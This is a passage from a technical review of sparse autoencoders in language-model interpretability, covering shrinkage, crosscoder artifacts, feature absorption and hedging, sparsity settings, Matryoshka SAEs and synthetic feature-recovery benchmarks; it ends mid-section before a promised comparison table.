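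Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced Gated SAEs, which avoid most of the bias during training. One part of the encoder decides which latents fire, and another estimates their scores. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part. In a one-layer model and in Pythia-2.8B, γ was close to 1 for Gated SAEs and below 1 for ordinary L1 SAEs. In the one-layer model, γ for the L1 SAEs fell further as λ increased. If the two parts of the encoder share their directions, a Gated SAE is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE.

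The penalty also seems to make the learned directions worse. In the one-layer model, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues froze the directions of an ordinary L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This fixed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap between the ordinary SAE and Gated SAEs in how well their reconstructions preserved the model's predictions.

Another remedy is p-annealing, which *Aligned Training* (2026) combines with its own method. P-annealing keeps the ReLU encoder but replaces the sum of the scores z in the penalty with the sum of zᵖ, and lowers p towards 0 during training. With λ = 0.4 and p = 0.5, the autoencoder returns an isolated feature of strength 1.0 at 0.89 instead of 0.8, and the lost strength shrinks to zero as p approaches 0.

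On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs with the same number of active latents, and at least as well as TopK SAEs. But reconstructions remain incomplete even without shrinkage. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

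### Recomputing the scores

Gao and colleagues also tested for shrinkage more directly. They kept each SAE's directions and choice of active latents, and recomputed only the scores to minimise the residual. Scores that shrinkage had made too low should then rise. The scores rose for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a single-author preprint, Bal (2026) repeated this test on a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, and each feature is off 95% of the time. After training, the model represented 22 features well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations and compared an L1 SAE with a TopK SAE, each with about four latents active at a time.

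| SAE | Average change in active scores | Reduction in squared residual |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The L1 scores were too low, as the derivation predicts. The TopK scores had no average bias, but recomputing them still removed about two thirds of the squared residual. Some TopK scores must therefore have been too high and others too low.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) chose TopK to avoid shrinkage, reasoning that TopK can learn precise feature strengths. Bal's results support the claim that TopK avoids shrinkage, but not the claim that its feature strengths are precise.

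### A shared concept that looks exclusive to one model

Shrinkage can also make a feature that two models share look exclusive to one of them. Researchers compare two models using a crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs both models' activations at once. Usually one is a base model and the other is a chat model trained from it. Each latent has one score but two decoder directions, one per model. If its direction for the base model has zero length, the latent seems to represent something that only the chat model has.

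Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that crosscoders with an L1 penalty often wrongly suggest that a concept is exclusive to one model. The penalty multiplies each latent's score by the sum of the lengths of its two directions, so it penalizes each model's direction separately. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.5 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model whenever it is on, and λ = 0.4. Soft thresholding subtracts λ/2 = 0.2 from each strength, which leaves 0.3 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

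A crosscoder can also use two latents for a shared concept, one for each model. The L1 penalty is no higher for these two latents than for a single shared one. Minder and colleagues expected BatchTopK to reduce both problems, because it does not penalize the length of a direction and because two latents count twice toward its limit on active latents.

"Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning" tested whether latents that seemed exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were also present in the base version. For each latent, it looked for a contribution in two parts of the base model's activations: the reconstruction error, where complete shrinkage would leave it, and the reconstruction, where other latents might have supplied it. A latent passed a check if little of its contribution was found there. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 such latents failed at least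 one check, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents mattered for the chat model's behaviour. They took activations from the base model, added the chat-model contributions of selected latents, and let the chat model compute the rest. They measured how much closer this brought the predictions to those of the unmodified chat model over nine tokens near the start of the response. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the latents that looked most exclusive to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by the lengths of their directions did not pick out the useful ones.

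With all latents included, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured about as much of the difference between the models as the other one, but the lengths of its directions poorly indicated which latents represented that difference.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

A feature can have a gain of zero even when an SAE latent's decoder direction lies along the same line, because the encoder determines whether the latent fires. A cosine match depends only on the decoder direction, so Bal presented each of the toy model's 22 well-represented features alone and checked whether its best-matching latent fired.

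Bal compared two TopK SAEs, a good one with k = 4 and a degraded one with k = 13. SAEs with k = 13 had a reconstruction error more than 30 times lower than those with k = 4, but only about 11% of the features had a cosine match of at least 0.90, compared with 100%. The matched latent never fired for 2 of the 22 features in the good SAE and 17 of the 22 in the degraded one.

The figure of 17 calls for caution. The paper's abstract describes these as features with a cosine match of at least 0.90, but most of them cannot be if so few features reached that level. Bal attributes most of the silent latents to competition, where other latents have larger readings and take all the places. Bal also repeated the experiment with stricter controls on randomness in the computation. In the repeat, 18 features reached 0.90 in the degraded SAE, and 3 of them had a silent latent. The good SAE again had 2.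 The result for the degraded SAE therefore depends heavily on the training run.

Both silent matches in the good SAE come from antipodal pairs, which are pairs of features that point in almost exactly opposite directions. In one pair, A and B, the cosine between the features is −0.9998, and the SAE learned a single latent for both that points along A. When A is on at strength 1, the latent's reading is about 1 and the latent fires. When B is on at strength 1, the reading is about −1, so the encoder sets the score to 0.

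Bal's cosine match ignored the sign, so the same latent counted as a near-perfect match for both features. A signed match would have been almost −1 for B, so the latent would not have counted as recovering it. For SAEs with non-negative scores, the signed version is the better measure.

An experimenter can't use the latent to monitor B, because its score is 0 both when B is on alone and when neither feature is on. They can still use it to steer the model towards B by making its score negative, which adds B's direction to the reconstruction. In the toy model, this raised the output for B 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. The encoder never produces negative scores itself.

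When features A and B point in opposite directions, the gain measured by injecting B can depend on whether A is already active. If no feature is active and no latent responds to the injection, injecting B at 0.4 gives a gain of 0. If A is already active at 1, the same injection lowers A's score to 0.6. The reconstruction then changes by 0.4 along B's direction, so the gain is 1.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes latents that can take positive or negative values, so that one latent can represent two opposing features. Researchers would then have to interpret the positive and negative values separately.

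Bal also ran a small audit of a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts such as beekeeping and cartography. For each concept, Bal wrote eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction. These directions are only estimates, so Bal lowered the required cosine match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a latent that met this threshold, and one of those latents never fired. With only seven matches, the true share of matched latents that never fire could be anywhere from under 1% to over 50%.

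## How sparse autoencoders merge features that occur together

In an error called absorption, a latent can stay inactive while its feature is present because another latent already supplies the feature's direction. This happens when an SAE merges a feature with one that always accompanies it, as "law" accompanies "contract law". If the SAE has too few latents, or too few can be active at once, it also merges features that are only loosely correlated, which makes the directions themselves wrong.

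### A parent and a child

Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1. The child feature b never appears without the parent feature a, but a also appears alone. If every active feature has strength 1, the SAE's only nonzero inputs are a and a + b. The table compares two dictionaries for these data.

| Directions | Scores on a | Scores on a + b | L1 total on a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
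| a and (a + b)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so the sparsity penalty decides between them, and it favours the second. This encoder produces its scores:

z₁ = ReLU((a − b)·x)

z₂ = ReLU(√2 b·x)

When the input is a + b, the −b in the first line cancels the contribution from a, so the parent latent does not activate even though the parent feature is present. If b accompanies a in 20% of cases, the parent latent detects its feature with precision 1 and recall 0.8.

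Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this error in *A is for Absorption* and proved that training can reach it gradually. In their proof, the parent's encoder direction is a − δb and the child's decoder direction is b + δa. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, while the L1 total on a + b falls steadily from 2 to 1 as δ increases. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer, which exaggerates the reduction. With its length fixed at 1, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

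Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. Suppose a TopK SAE allows only one active latent per input, and each latent's activation is the input's projection onto its decoder direction. On the input a + b, the merged latent's activation is 1.41 and the parent latent's is 1, so TopK keeps only the merged one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features with k = 2.

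When features vary in strength, as real ones do, absorption is often partial. In another simulation, the parent feature's strength varied while the child's stayed at 1. When both features were on, parent strengths of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.75 produced parent latent activations of 0.22, 0.12 and 0. The child latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent's direction each time, and the parent latent added only what was missing. Absorption was also partial when the child appeared without its parent in 5% of cases. The parent latent's activation was then 1.0 when the parent was alone and 0.67 when the child was also on.

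### What an injection test shows

The frozen injection test can miss absorption. If a is on at strength 1 and we inject b at strength 1, the reconstruction changes by exactly b, so the gain is 1 and there is no leakage between directions. The problem is visible only in the scores. The parent's score drops from 1 to 0, whereas in the faithful dictionary it would stay at 1.

Injections outside the usual range are more revealing. Injecting b at 1.5 into the same activation changes the reconstruction by 0.5a + 1.5b, so the leakage has a length of 0.33. Injecting b where a is off gives a leakage of 1, since the merged latent always writes both directions. This result exposes the merged direction, but we can't infer much from it about errors on ordinary text, because the network never produces such an activation.

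### First letters in real models

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues needed a feature with known labels and many natural children, so they chose the first letter of a word. For example, "short" is a child of "starts with S" because every occurrence of "short" starts with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, asked for the first letter of another word, and took the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect the letter from the activation, and found the latent whose encoder direction best matched the probe.

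In one Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 detected "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", where latent 1085 fired instead. The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

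The researchers tested whether the model used the letter information in latent 1085, the "short" latent, by ablating each latent, which means setting its score to zero and measuring the effect on the model's output. The effect was the change in how far the model's score for the correct letter exceeded its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this margin by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by much less than 0.5. When they first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the letter information in this latent, which a cosine alone could not have shown.

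They then counted such cases automatically:

1. Find the latent, or small group of latents, that best detects a letter.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents are silent.
3. For each word, estimate the effect of ablating each active latent.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
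5. Divide the count by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own L1 and TopK SAEs for two other small models. The rate varied widely between letters and between SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later reported an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with about 40 active latents on Gemma-2-2B.

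The original absorption count is probably too low, because it only includes cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates in their place. *SAEBench* (2025) revised it to include partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The ablation step also limits the method to layers 0–17. In later layers, Gemma-2-2B has already copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so changing the original word has little effect.

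### Why width and sparsity settings do not remove it

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0, the average number of latents that fire per activation. A wider SAE has room for more specific latents, each of which can absorb a more general parent feature. When fewer latents can fire, not needing a separate one for the parent frees a larger share of them for other features.

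As L0 rose and more latents could fire, the first-letter latents went from high precision and low recall to low precision and high recall. Precision fell because they also fired on words with other first letters. The average F1 score peaked at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 tested. No SAE matched the probes at any setting.

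Width also affects feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a large dictionary replace one general latent in a small one. For example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found one latent for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L". To detect splits, they checked whether adding one more latent to a classifier raised its F1 score by more than 0.03. Such a split does little harm, since an analyst can find both latents and combine them. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists and looks correct on most examples.

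Bussmann and colleagues found that a general latent stopped firing on a specific case in a larger SAE, using a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. If every occurrence of a parent feature comes with some child feature that has its own latent, the SAE no longer needs a separate latent for the parent. It then represents the parent's direction only as part of the children's directions.

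Sparsity can also remove the children and keep the parent. *HiPACE* (2026) calls this case "absorption" and calculates when it lowers the loss. Suppose k children of one parent are on together, and each adds a part of length α that the others don't share. If every active latent adds λ to the loss, separate latents add kλ, while one parent latent adds λ plus kα² for the parts it doesn't reconstruct. The parent alone gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For three children with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375.

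### Hedging in an SAE with one latent

Absorption needs enough latents for both features. When the SAE is too narrow, it mixes them into one latent, an error that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging. The simplest case has a single latent with direction d of length 1, which the SAE uses for both reading and writing, and no offsets. The reconstruction is (d·x)d, and the squared residual is

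‖x‖² − (d·x)²

The best direction is therefore the one with the largest average of (d·x)². Let a appear alone in a share p of activations and together with b in a share q. If d is at an angle θ from a towards b, the average is

p cos²θ + q (cos θ + sin θ)²

Setting its slope to zero gives

tan 2θ = 2q/p

If the parent feature a appears alone with probability p and with its child b with probability q, the latent matches a only when q = 0. When a appears alone in 30% of activations and with b in 10%, the best latent is 17° from a. When those percentages are swapped, the angle is 40°, close to the 45° of an equal mixture. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso calculated the training loss for both cases and found the minimum between a and a + b, with or without an L1 penalty. They also trained a one-latent SAE on data with p = 0.2 and q = 0.05. The child's share of the latent was about a quarter of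 the parent's, and the formula gives 0.24.

Unlike absorption, hedging causes leakage between directions. With θ = 17°, the gain is 0.92 when the parent is injected and 0.08 when the child is injected, and the leakage is 0.28 in both cases. A latent that matched the parent exactly would have a gain of 1 for the parent and 0 for the child, with no leakage.

In an SAE with offsets, when the two features were independent, the trained latent matched the first feature exactly, and the decoder's offset supplied the average amount of the second. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature. So correlation causes hedging in these SAEs, but co-occurrence alone doesn't.

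A stronger L1 penalty helps prevent merging only when the features are positively correlated and the second sometimes appears alone. A mixed latent then also fires on the second feature alone, which increases the penalty. A child feature that appears only with its parent causes no extra firing, and neither does a negative component of the second feature. In every case where the features were merely correlated, adding a second latent let the SAE recover both exactly. For a parent and child, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

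### Hedging in language models

To detect hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso had to look for a side effect. If an existing latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part when the feature gets its own latent. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. As a control, they continued training the original SAEs on the same additional data without new latents. They then compared the old latents' decoder directions in the expanded and control SAEs, measured how much of the difference lay in the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the amount for 64 random directions. This is in effect a refitted test that adds capacity instead of a signal.

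The result, called the hedging degree, was highest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but remained above zero even at 65,536 latents. The decline is better evidence of hedging than the remaining value, because random directions could be too weak a control. Trained latents tend to point where activations vary most, and ordinary training may also move the old latents in those directions.

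One example fits this explanation well. When the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, the new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that those links use.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still learn wrong directions if too few of them can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give an example with two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. The features are a and b from above, with a alone in 40% of activations and both together in 40%. Latents along a and b leave out one feature whenever both are on, so the average squared residual is 0.4. Turning the first latent 34° towards b lowers it to 0.154. Absorption would do even better here, since latents along a and (a + b)/√2 leave no residual.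 The tilt matters more when each feature can appear alone, because then no pair of latents removes the residual completely.

They also prove a general result for perpendicular features. Suppose latent i fires at strength mᵢ while another feature is active at strength mⱼ but is not selected. Turning latent i towards the missing feature by a small amount ε reduces the squared residual by about 2ε mᵢmⱼ. On all other inputs, the error grows only with ε², so a small enough turn always lowers the total error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training moves away from it.

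Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five features that were each on 40% of the time, so on average two were on at once. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for four of the features picked up a positive amount of the fifth when it was positively correlated with them, a negative amount when the correlation was negative, and none when it was zero. This pattern doesn't follow from the proof, because in its setting the tilt is positive for any pair that ever occurs together. The likely reason is that the proof leaves out offsets. In the hedging experiments, offsets removed the effect of chance co-occurrence.

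When the data had 50 features, with an average of 11 active at once, an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong. At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. The trained SAE with an L0 of 5 nevertheless had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit (4.88). Someone comparing SAEs by explained variance at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

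The gain in an injection test can be just as misleading. In the example with one active latent, suppose a is on at strength 1 and we inject b at 0.9. The correct dictionary keeps only a, so its gain is 0. The tilted dictionary is wrong but has a higher gain of 0.31, and its error shows only in its leakage of 0.46 towards a.

### Finding the right number

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose comparing SAEs by the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when many latents contain part of the same feature. In the simulations, this average was lowest at the true L0. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it suggested an L0 of about 200–250, and sparse probing also worked best near that L0. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

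This conflicts with the first-letter results, where latents for single letters were cleanest at an L0 of 25–100. The SAEs and tasks differed, but there may also be no single correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one setting can be too low for some latents and too high for others. They recommend their measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, since its minimum is often broad. The measure also relies on the true directions being nearly perpendicular, but related features in a language model may overlap. The right L0 is also not enough by itself, since the BatchTopK SAE in the test by Korznikov and colleagues had the correct sparsity and still missed almost every feature.

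It is safer to start training with L0 too high than too low. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and decreased to the correct value of 11 during training learned the right features, while those whose L0 started at 2 and increased kept many wrong ones.

| | Absorption | Hedging | L0 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Needs a child that rarely or never appears alone | Any correlation; the sign of the mixing follows its sign | Any correlation; the sign of the mixing follows its sign |
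| More latents | Worse | Better | The SAE needs a higher L0 |
| Lower L0 | Worse | Slightly worse for BatchTopK | Worse |
| Injecting b while a is on | Full gain, no leakage between directions, but a's score falls | Low gain, with leakage towards a | Partial gain, with leakage towards a |

### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested dictionaries each have to reconstruct the activation. Bussmann and colleagues add up the squared residuals:

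L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m uses only the first m latents. In the parent and child example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent and each dictionary has an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4. If the parent latent does not fire on a + b, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared residual is 2. If the latent fires at 1, the squared residual is 1. Absorption therefore raises the inner dictionary's squared residual by 1. It lowers the penalty by only 0.4 there and about 0.23 in the outer dictionary, so the total loss increases.

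On Gemma-2-2B, with five nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents, this lowered the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. Explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. Some loss of explained variance is expected, because the SAE can no longer save latents through absorption.

The less visible drawback is hedging, because an inner dictionary is a narrow SAE and the formula for tan 2θ also applies to its parent latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore multiply each inner term of the loss by a weight β. Setting β = 0 gives an ordinary SAE, which absorbs, while a very large β leads to hedging. Absorption adds a negative component of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder and hedging adds a positive one, so an intermediate β can make them cancel.

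In a simulation with one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of β = 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. When the children instead accompanied the parent in 2%, 20% and 50% of cases, no single weight suited all three. At the best value, 0.17, the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child, and the rarest child's latent still absorbed slightly. On Gemma-2-2B, a Matryoshka SAE with each inner weight set to 0.75 times the next outer weight beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE on most measures.

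*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training also does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

Other proposals change the encoder or the objective. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses a matching-pursuit encoder, which subtracts each latent's contribution before picking the next. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), simulations show that an encoder of this type captures hierarchies that ordinary SAEs miss. But the encoder alone can't undo absorption in an existing dictionary. If the dictionary has latents along a and (a + b)/√2, the encoder would pick the merged latent first for the input a + b, leaving no residual.

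*Tree SAE* (2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE's structure. *C²R* (2026) instead attributes the problem to ordinary objectives, which measure sparsity one activation at a time and so don't require a parent to use the same latent across activations. It adds a term that rewards this consistency, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. If that result holds up, the method would avoid the loss of explained variance that Matryoshka SAEs incur, but good reconstruction does not rule out hedging.

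## Which features are recovered from synthetic activations

Absorption and hedging are easiest to see with two or three features. Researchers generate all the activations themselves to find out how many features an SAE recovers when there are thousands. They choose a direction for each feature, decide how often and how strongly it is active, and add up the active features to make each activation. They then train an SAE on the activations alone and compare its latents with the chosen directions. They know every feature in the data, whereas an injection test adds one known signal to activations whose other features are unknown. They can therefore also count the features the SAE missed and the latents that match no feature. These counts apply only to data generated in the same way.

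### The result that made SAEs look promising

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested whether an L1 SAE could recover known features from synthetic activations. The data had twice as many features as dimensions. The feature directions were random, some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The SAE had one latent per feature. The researchers thought it might well reconstruct the data using the wrong directions, but to their slight surprise, its directions closely matched the true ones.

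The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) measures how well an SAE recovers the true features. It is the average, over all true features, of each feature's cosine similarity to the closest SAE direction. The MMCS was high for L1 penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3. With smaller penalties, the SAE could still reconstruct the data well, but its directions didn't match the true features.

SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as features also recovered nearly all the features, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. This was encouraging because nobody knows how many features a real network has, and a researcher could just choose a large enough dictionary. But when the Conjecture team applied the method to a small language model, the results differed enough from the synthetic ones that the team called for further experiments.

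### Recovery as a function of frequency

Two features per dimension is mild crowding. SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension, so Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features are independent and have strengths of around 1. In the first version of the data, each feature is active in 0.625% of activations. On this version, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and BatchTopK recovered almost none. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did as badly as BatchTopK.

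In the second version, the frequencies range from 6.3% down to about 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. TopK recovered 43% of the features, compared with 7–9% for the other three types. The recovery curve R(p) is the share of features with frequency p that the SAE recovers. For all four types, R(p) was high only at the upper end of the frequency range. Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more features of medium frequency, but missed some of the most frequent ones.

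The totals also roughly indicate where the curve falls. If an SAE recovered every feature above some frequency and none below it, a total of 8% would imply a cutoff frequency of about 3%, and TopK's 43% would imply one of about 0.09%. Features above the 3% cutoff account for over half of all firings, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data with them alone. A feature at the bottom of the range appears only about three times in a million activations, so an SAE has few chances to learn it during training.

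This order has some theoretical support. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that a dictionary with too few latents recovers the most frequent features first, and more of them as it grows. The proof requires the right sparsity and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. This result can't fully explain the missing features here, because these SAEs had enough latents for every feature. An SAE that recovered 8% of 3,200 features had more than 2,900 latents left over, and most of them matched no feature well.

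### Learning directions without detecting features

The data of Korznikov and colleagues may have too few dimensions for an SAE to detect the features reliably, even if the SAE has the right directions. The compressed sensing rule given earlier requires at least a constant times K log(N/K) dimensions, and K log(N/K) here is 20 × ln(160) ≈ 101. The data have 100 dimensions, and common solvers need about twice as many.

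A one-step encoder does worse than those solvers. In 100 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.1, so the other active features add interference of about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45 to each reading, or slightly more because strengths vary. An active feature adds only about 1 to its own reading. Since about 3,180 features are off, many of them will have high readings by chance. If an encoder read every true direction and kept the 20 largest readings, only about 7 would belong to active features.

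TopK nevertheless learned almost every direction in the first version. This is possible because interference averages out over many activations. Even if only a third of a latent's firings are correct, that is far above chance, since each feature is on in only 0.625% of activations. But by the same estimate, most of TopK's firings would be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues measured only directions, so their 99.9% figure doesn't show that anyone could use the latents to tell which features are present.

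### A larger benchmark with related features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a less crowded dataset that includes correlation and hierarchy. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and a feature's largest cosine with any other averages about 0.15. They generate each activation in four steps:

1. Draw correlated random numbers, one per feature, and switch on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds give frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%.
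2. Draw a strength for each active feature, averaging 5 for the most frequent features and 4 for the rarest.
3. Apply the hierarchy, which covers 10,880 features in 128 trees. A child stays on only if its parent is on, at most one child per parent stays on, and stronger parents make their children stronger.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add the results, and add a constant offset.

On average, 34 features are active, 25 of them among the 4,096 most frequent. An active feature is nearly five times as strong as the typical interference along its direction, compared with about twice as strong in Korznikov and colleagues' data.

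Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect a language model always to have more features than its SAE has latents. They trained each SAE on 200 million activations and measured directions and firing separately.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures directions. An algorithm pairs latents with features, using each at most once, so that the total cosine is as high as possible. For L latents with directions w_j and N features with directions d_i,

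MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |w_j · d_i|

where the sum runs over the pairs. Using each latent only once makes the MCC stricter than the MMCS. In the French and law example from the first section, the halfway component has a cosine of 0.89 with both features, so the MMCS is 0.89. The MCC has to pair one of the features with the difference component, at 0.45, and so falls to 0.67.

MCC is an average, so it doesn't show how match quality varies across latents. An MCC of 0.79 could mean that every latent is 38° away from its feature, or that three quarters of the latents match their features perfectly and the rest do no better than random directions, which would score about 0.15.

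The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best, and uses F1 to measure how well the latent's firing matches the feature's presence. It averages the F1 scores over latents, so a feature that has no latent does not lower the result.

The table gives averages over five training runs, from Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* documentation. In all but one column, about 25 latents are active at a time, which is the true number of active features among the 4,096 most frequent.

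| SAE type | MCC | F1 | F1 with 20 active latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.824 | 0.795 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.444 | 0.835 |
| L1 | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.578 | 0.765 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the best directions and their latents fired most accurately, but they explained less variance than every other type except L1 SAEs. With fewer active latents, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs detected features better, although their directions, measured by MCC, became slightly less accurate. Decode Research attributes this to absorption, which reduces the number of active latents the SAE needs, so forcing 25 to fire produces false detections. The best sparsity for directions therefore differs from the best sparsity for detection, as Shi and colleagues also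 point out.

No SAE detected features nearly as well as supervised linear probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, and these probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. Fixed directions were therefore enough to detect these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs failed to find those directions. The comparison slightly favours the probes because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1.

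Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the data. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for every SAE type except Matryoshka and slightly lowered F1. Making each feature's strength more variable improved the MCC but worsened F1 for all types, because weak firings became hard to tell from interference. When strengths varied most, the plain L1 SAE had the best MCC, a result they could not explain.

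### Matching pursuit and the fitting of interference

The matching pursuit SAE explained the most variance and had the lowest F1. At each step, its encoder picks the latent with the largest projection onto the current residual, and here it ran for 25 steps.

Every step lowers the residual as long as some latent has a positive projection onto it, even if that latent's feature is absent. If the encoder has correctly subtracted every active feature that has a latent, the residual still contains the active features without one, about nine per activation. The encoder then uses its remaining steps on latents that overlap with this residual by chance.

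Fitting interference reduces the residual more when the features are more crowded. With 4,096 random latents, the latent that happens to overlap most with the residual removes about 5% of the residual's squared length in 256 dimensions, 1.7% in 768 and 0.8% in 1,536.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. As fewer dimensions crowded the features together, explained variance rose for matching pursuit SAEs but fell for the other types, even though matching pursuit's MCC and F1 dropped. They conclude that more expressive encoders can easily overfit, and that this may be why simple encoders are hard to beat in practice.

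The benchmark result shows that a step-by-step encoder does badly when the dictionary is too small, but not that it would do badly with a complete one. When O'Neill and colleagues supplied the true directions for every feature, searching for the best scores beat the SAE's encoder. The benchmark's SAEs leave out three quarters of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also made the encoder take all its steps even when fewer features were active, because stopping early had not helped in previous work.

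The other SAE types probably also gain from fitting features that have no latent. By a rough count, a perfect dictionary for the 4,096 most frequent features would explain about three quarters of the variance, because it would leave out 9 of the 34 active features. Every SAE in the table explained at least that much, even though its directions were imperfect. Hedging would produce this result, because it recovers some of the missing features' variance.

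### Two sets of scores on the same benchmark

Explained variance was a poor guide to recovery in both studies, but the SAEs that recovered features best differed. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again did best and Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK, found Matryoshka best. The table compares their SAEs (the designers' runs) with those of Korznikov and colleagues (the independent runs), all with about 20 active latents.

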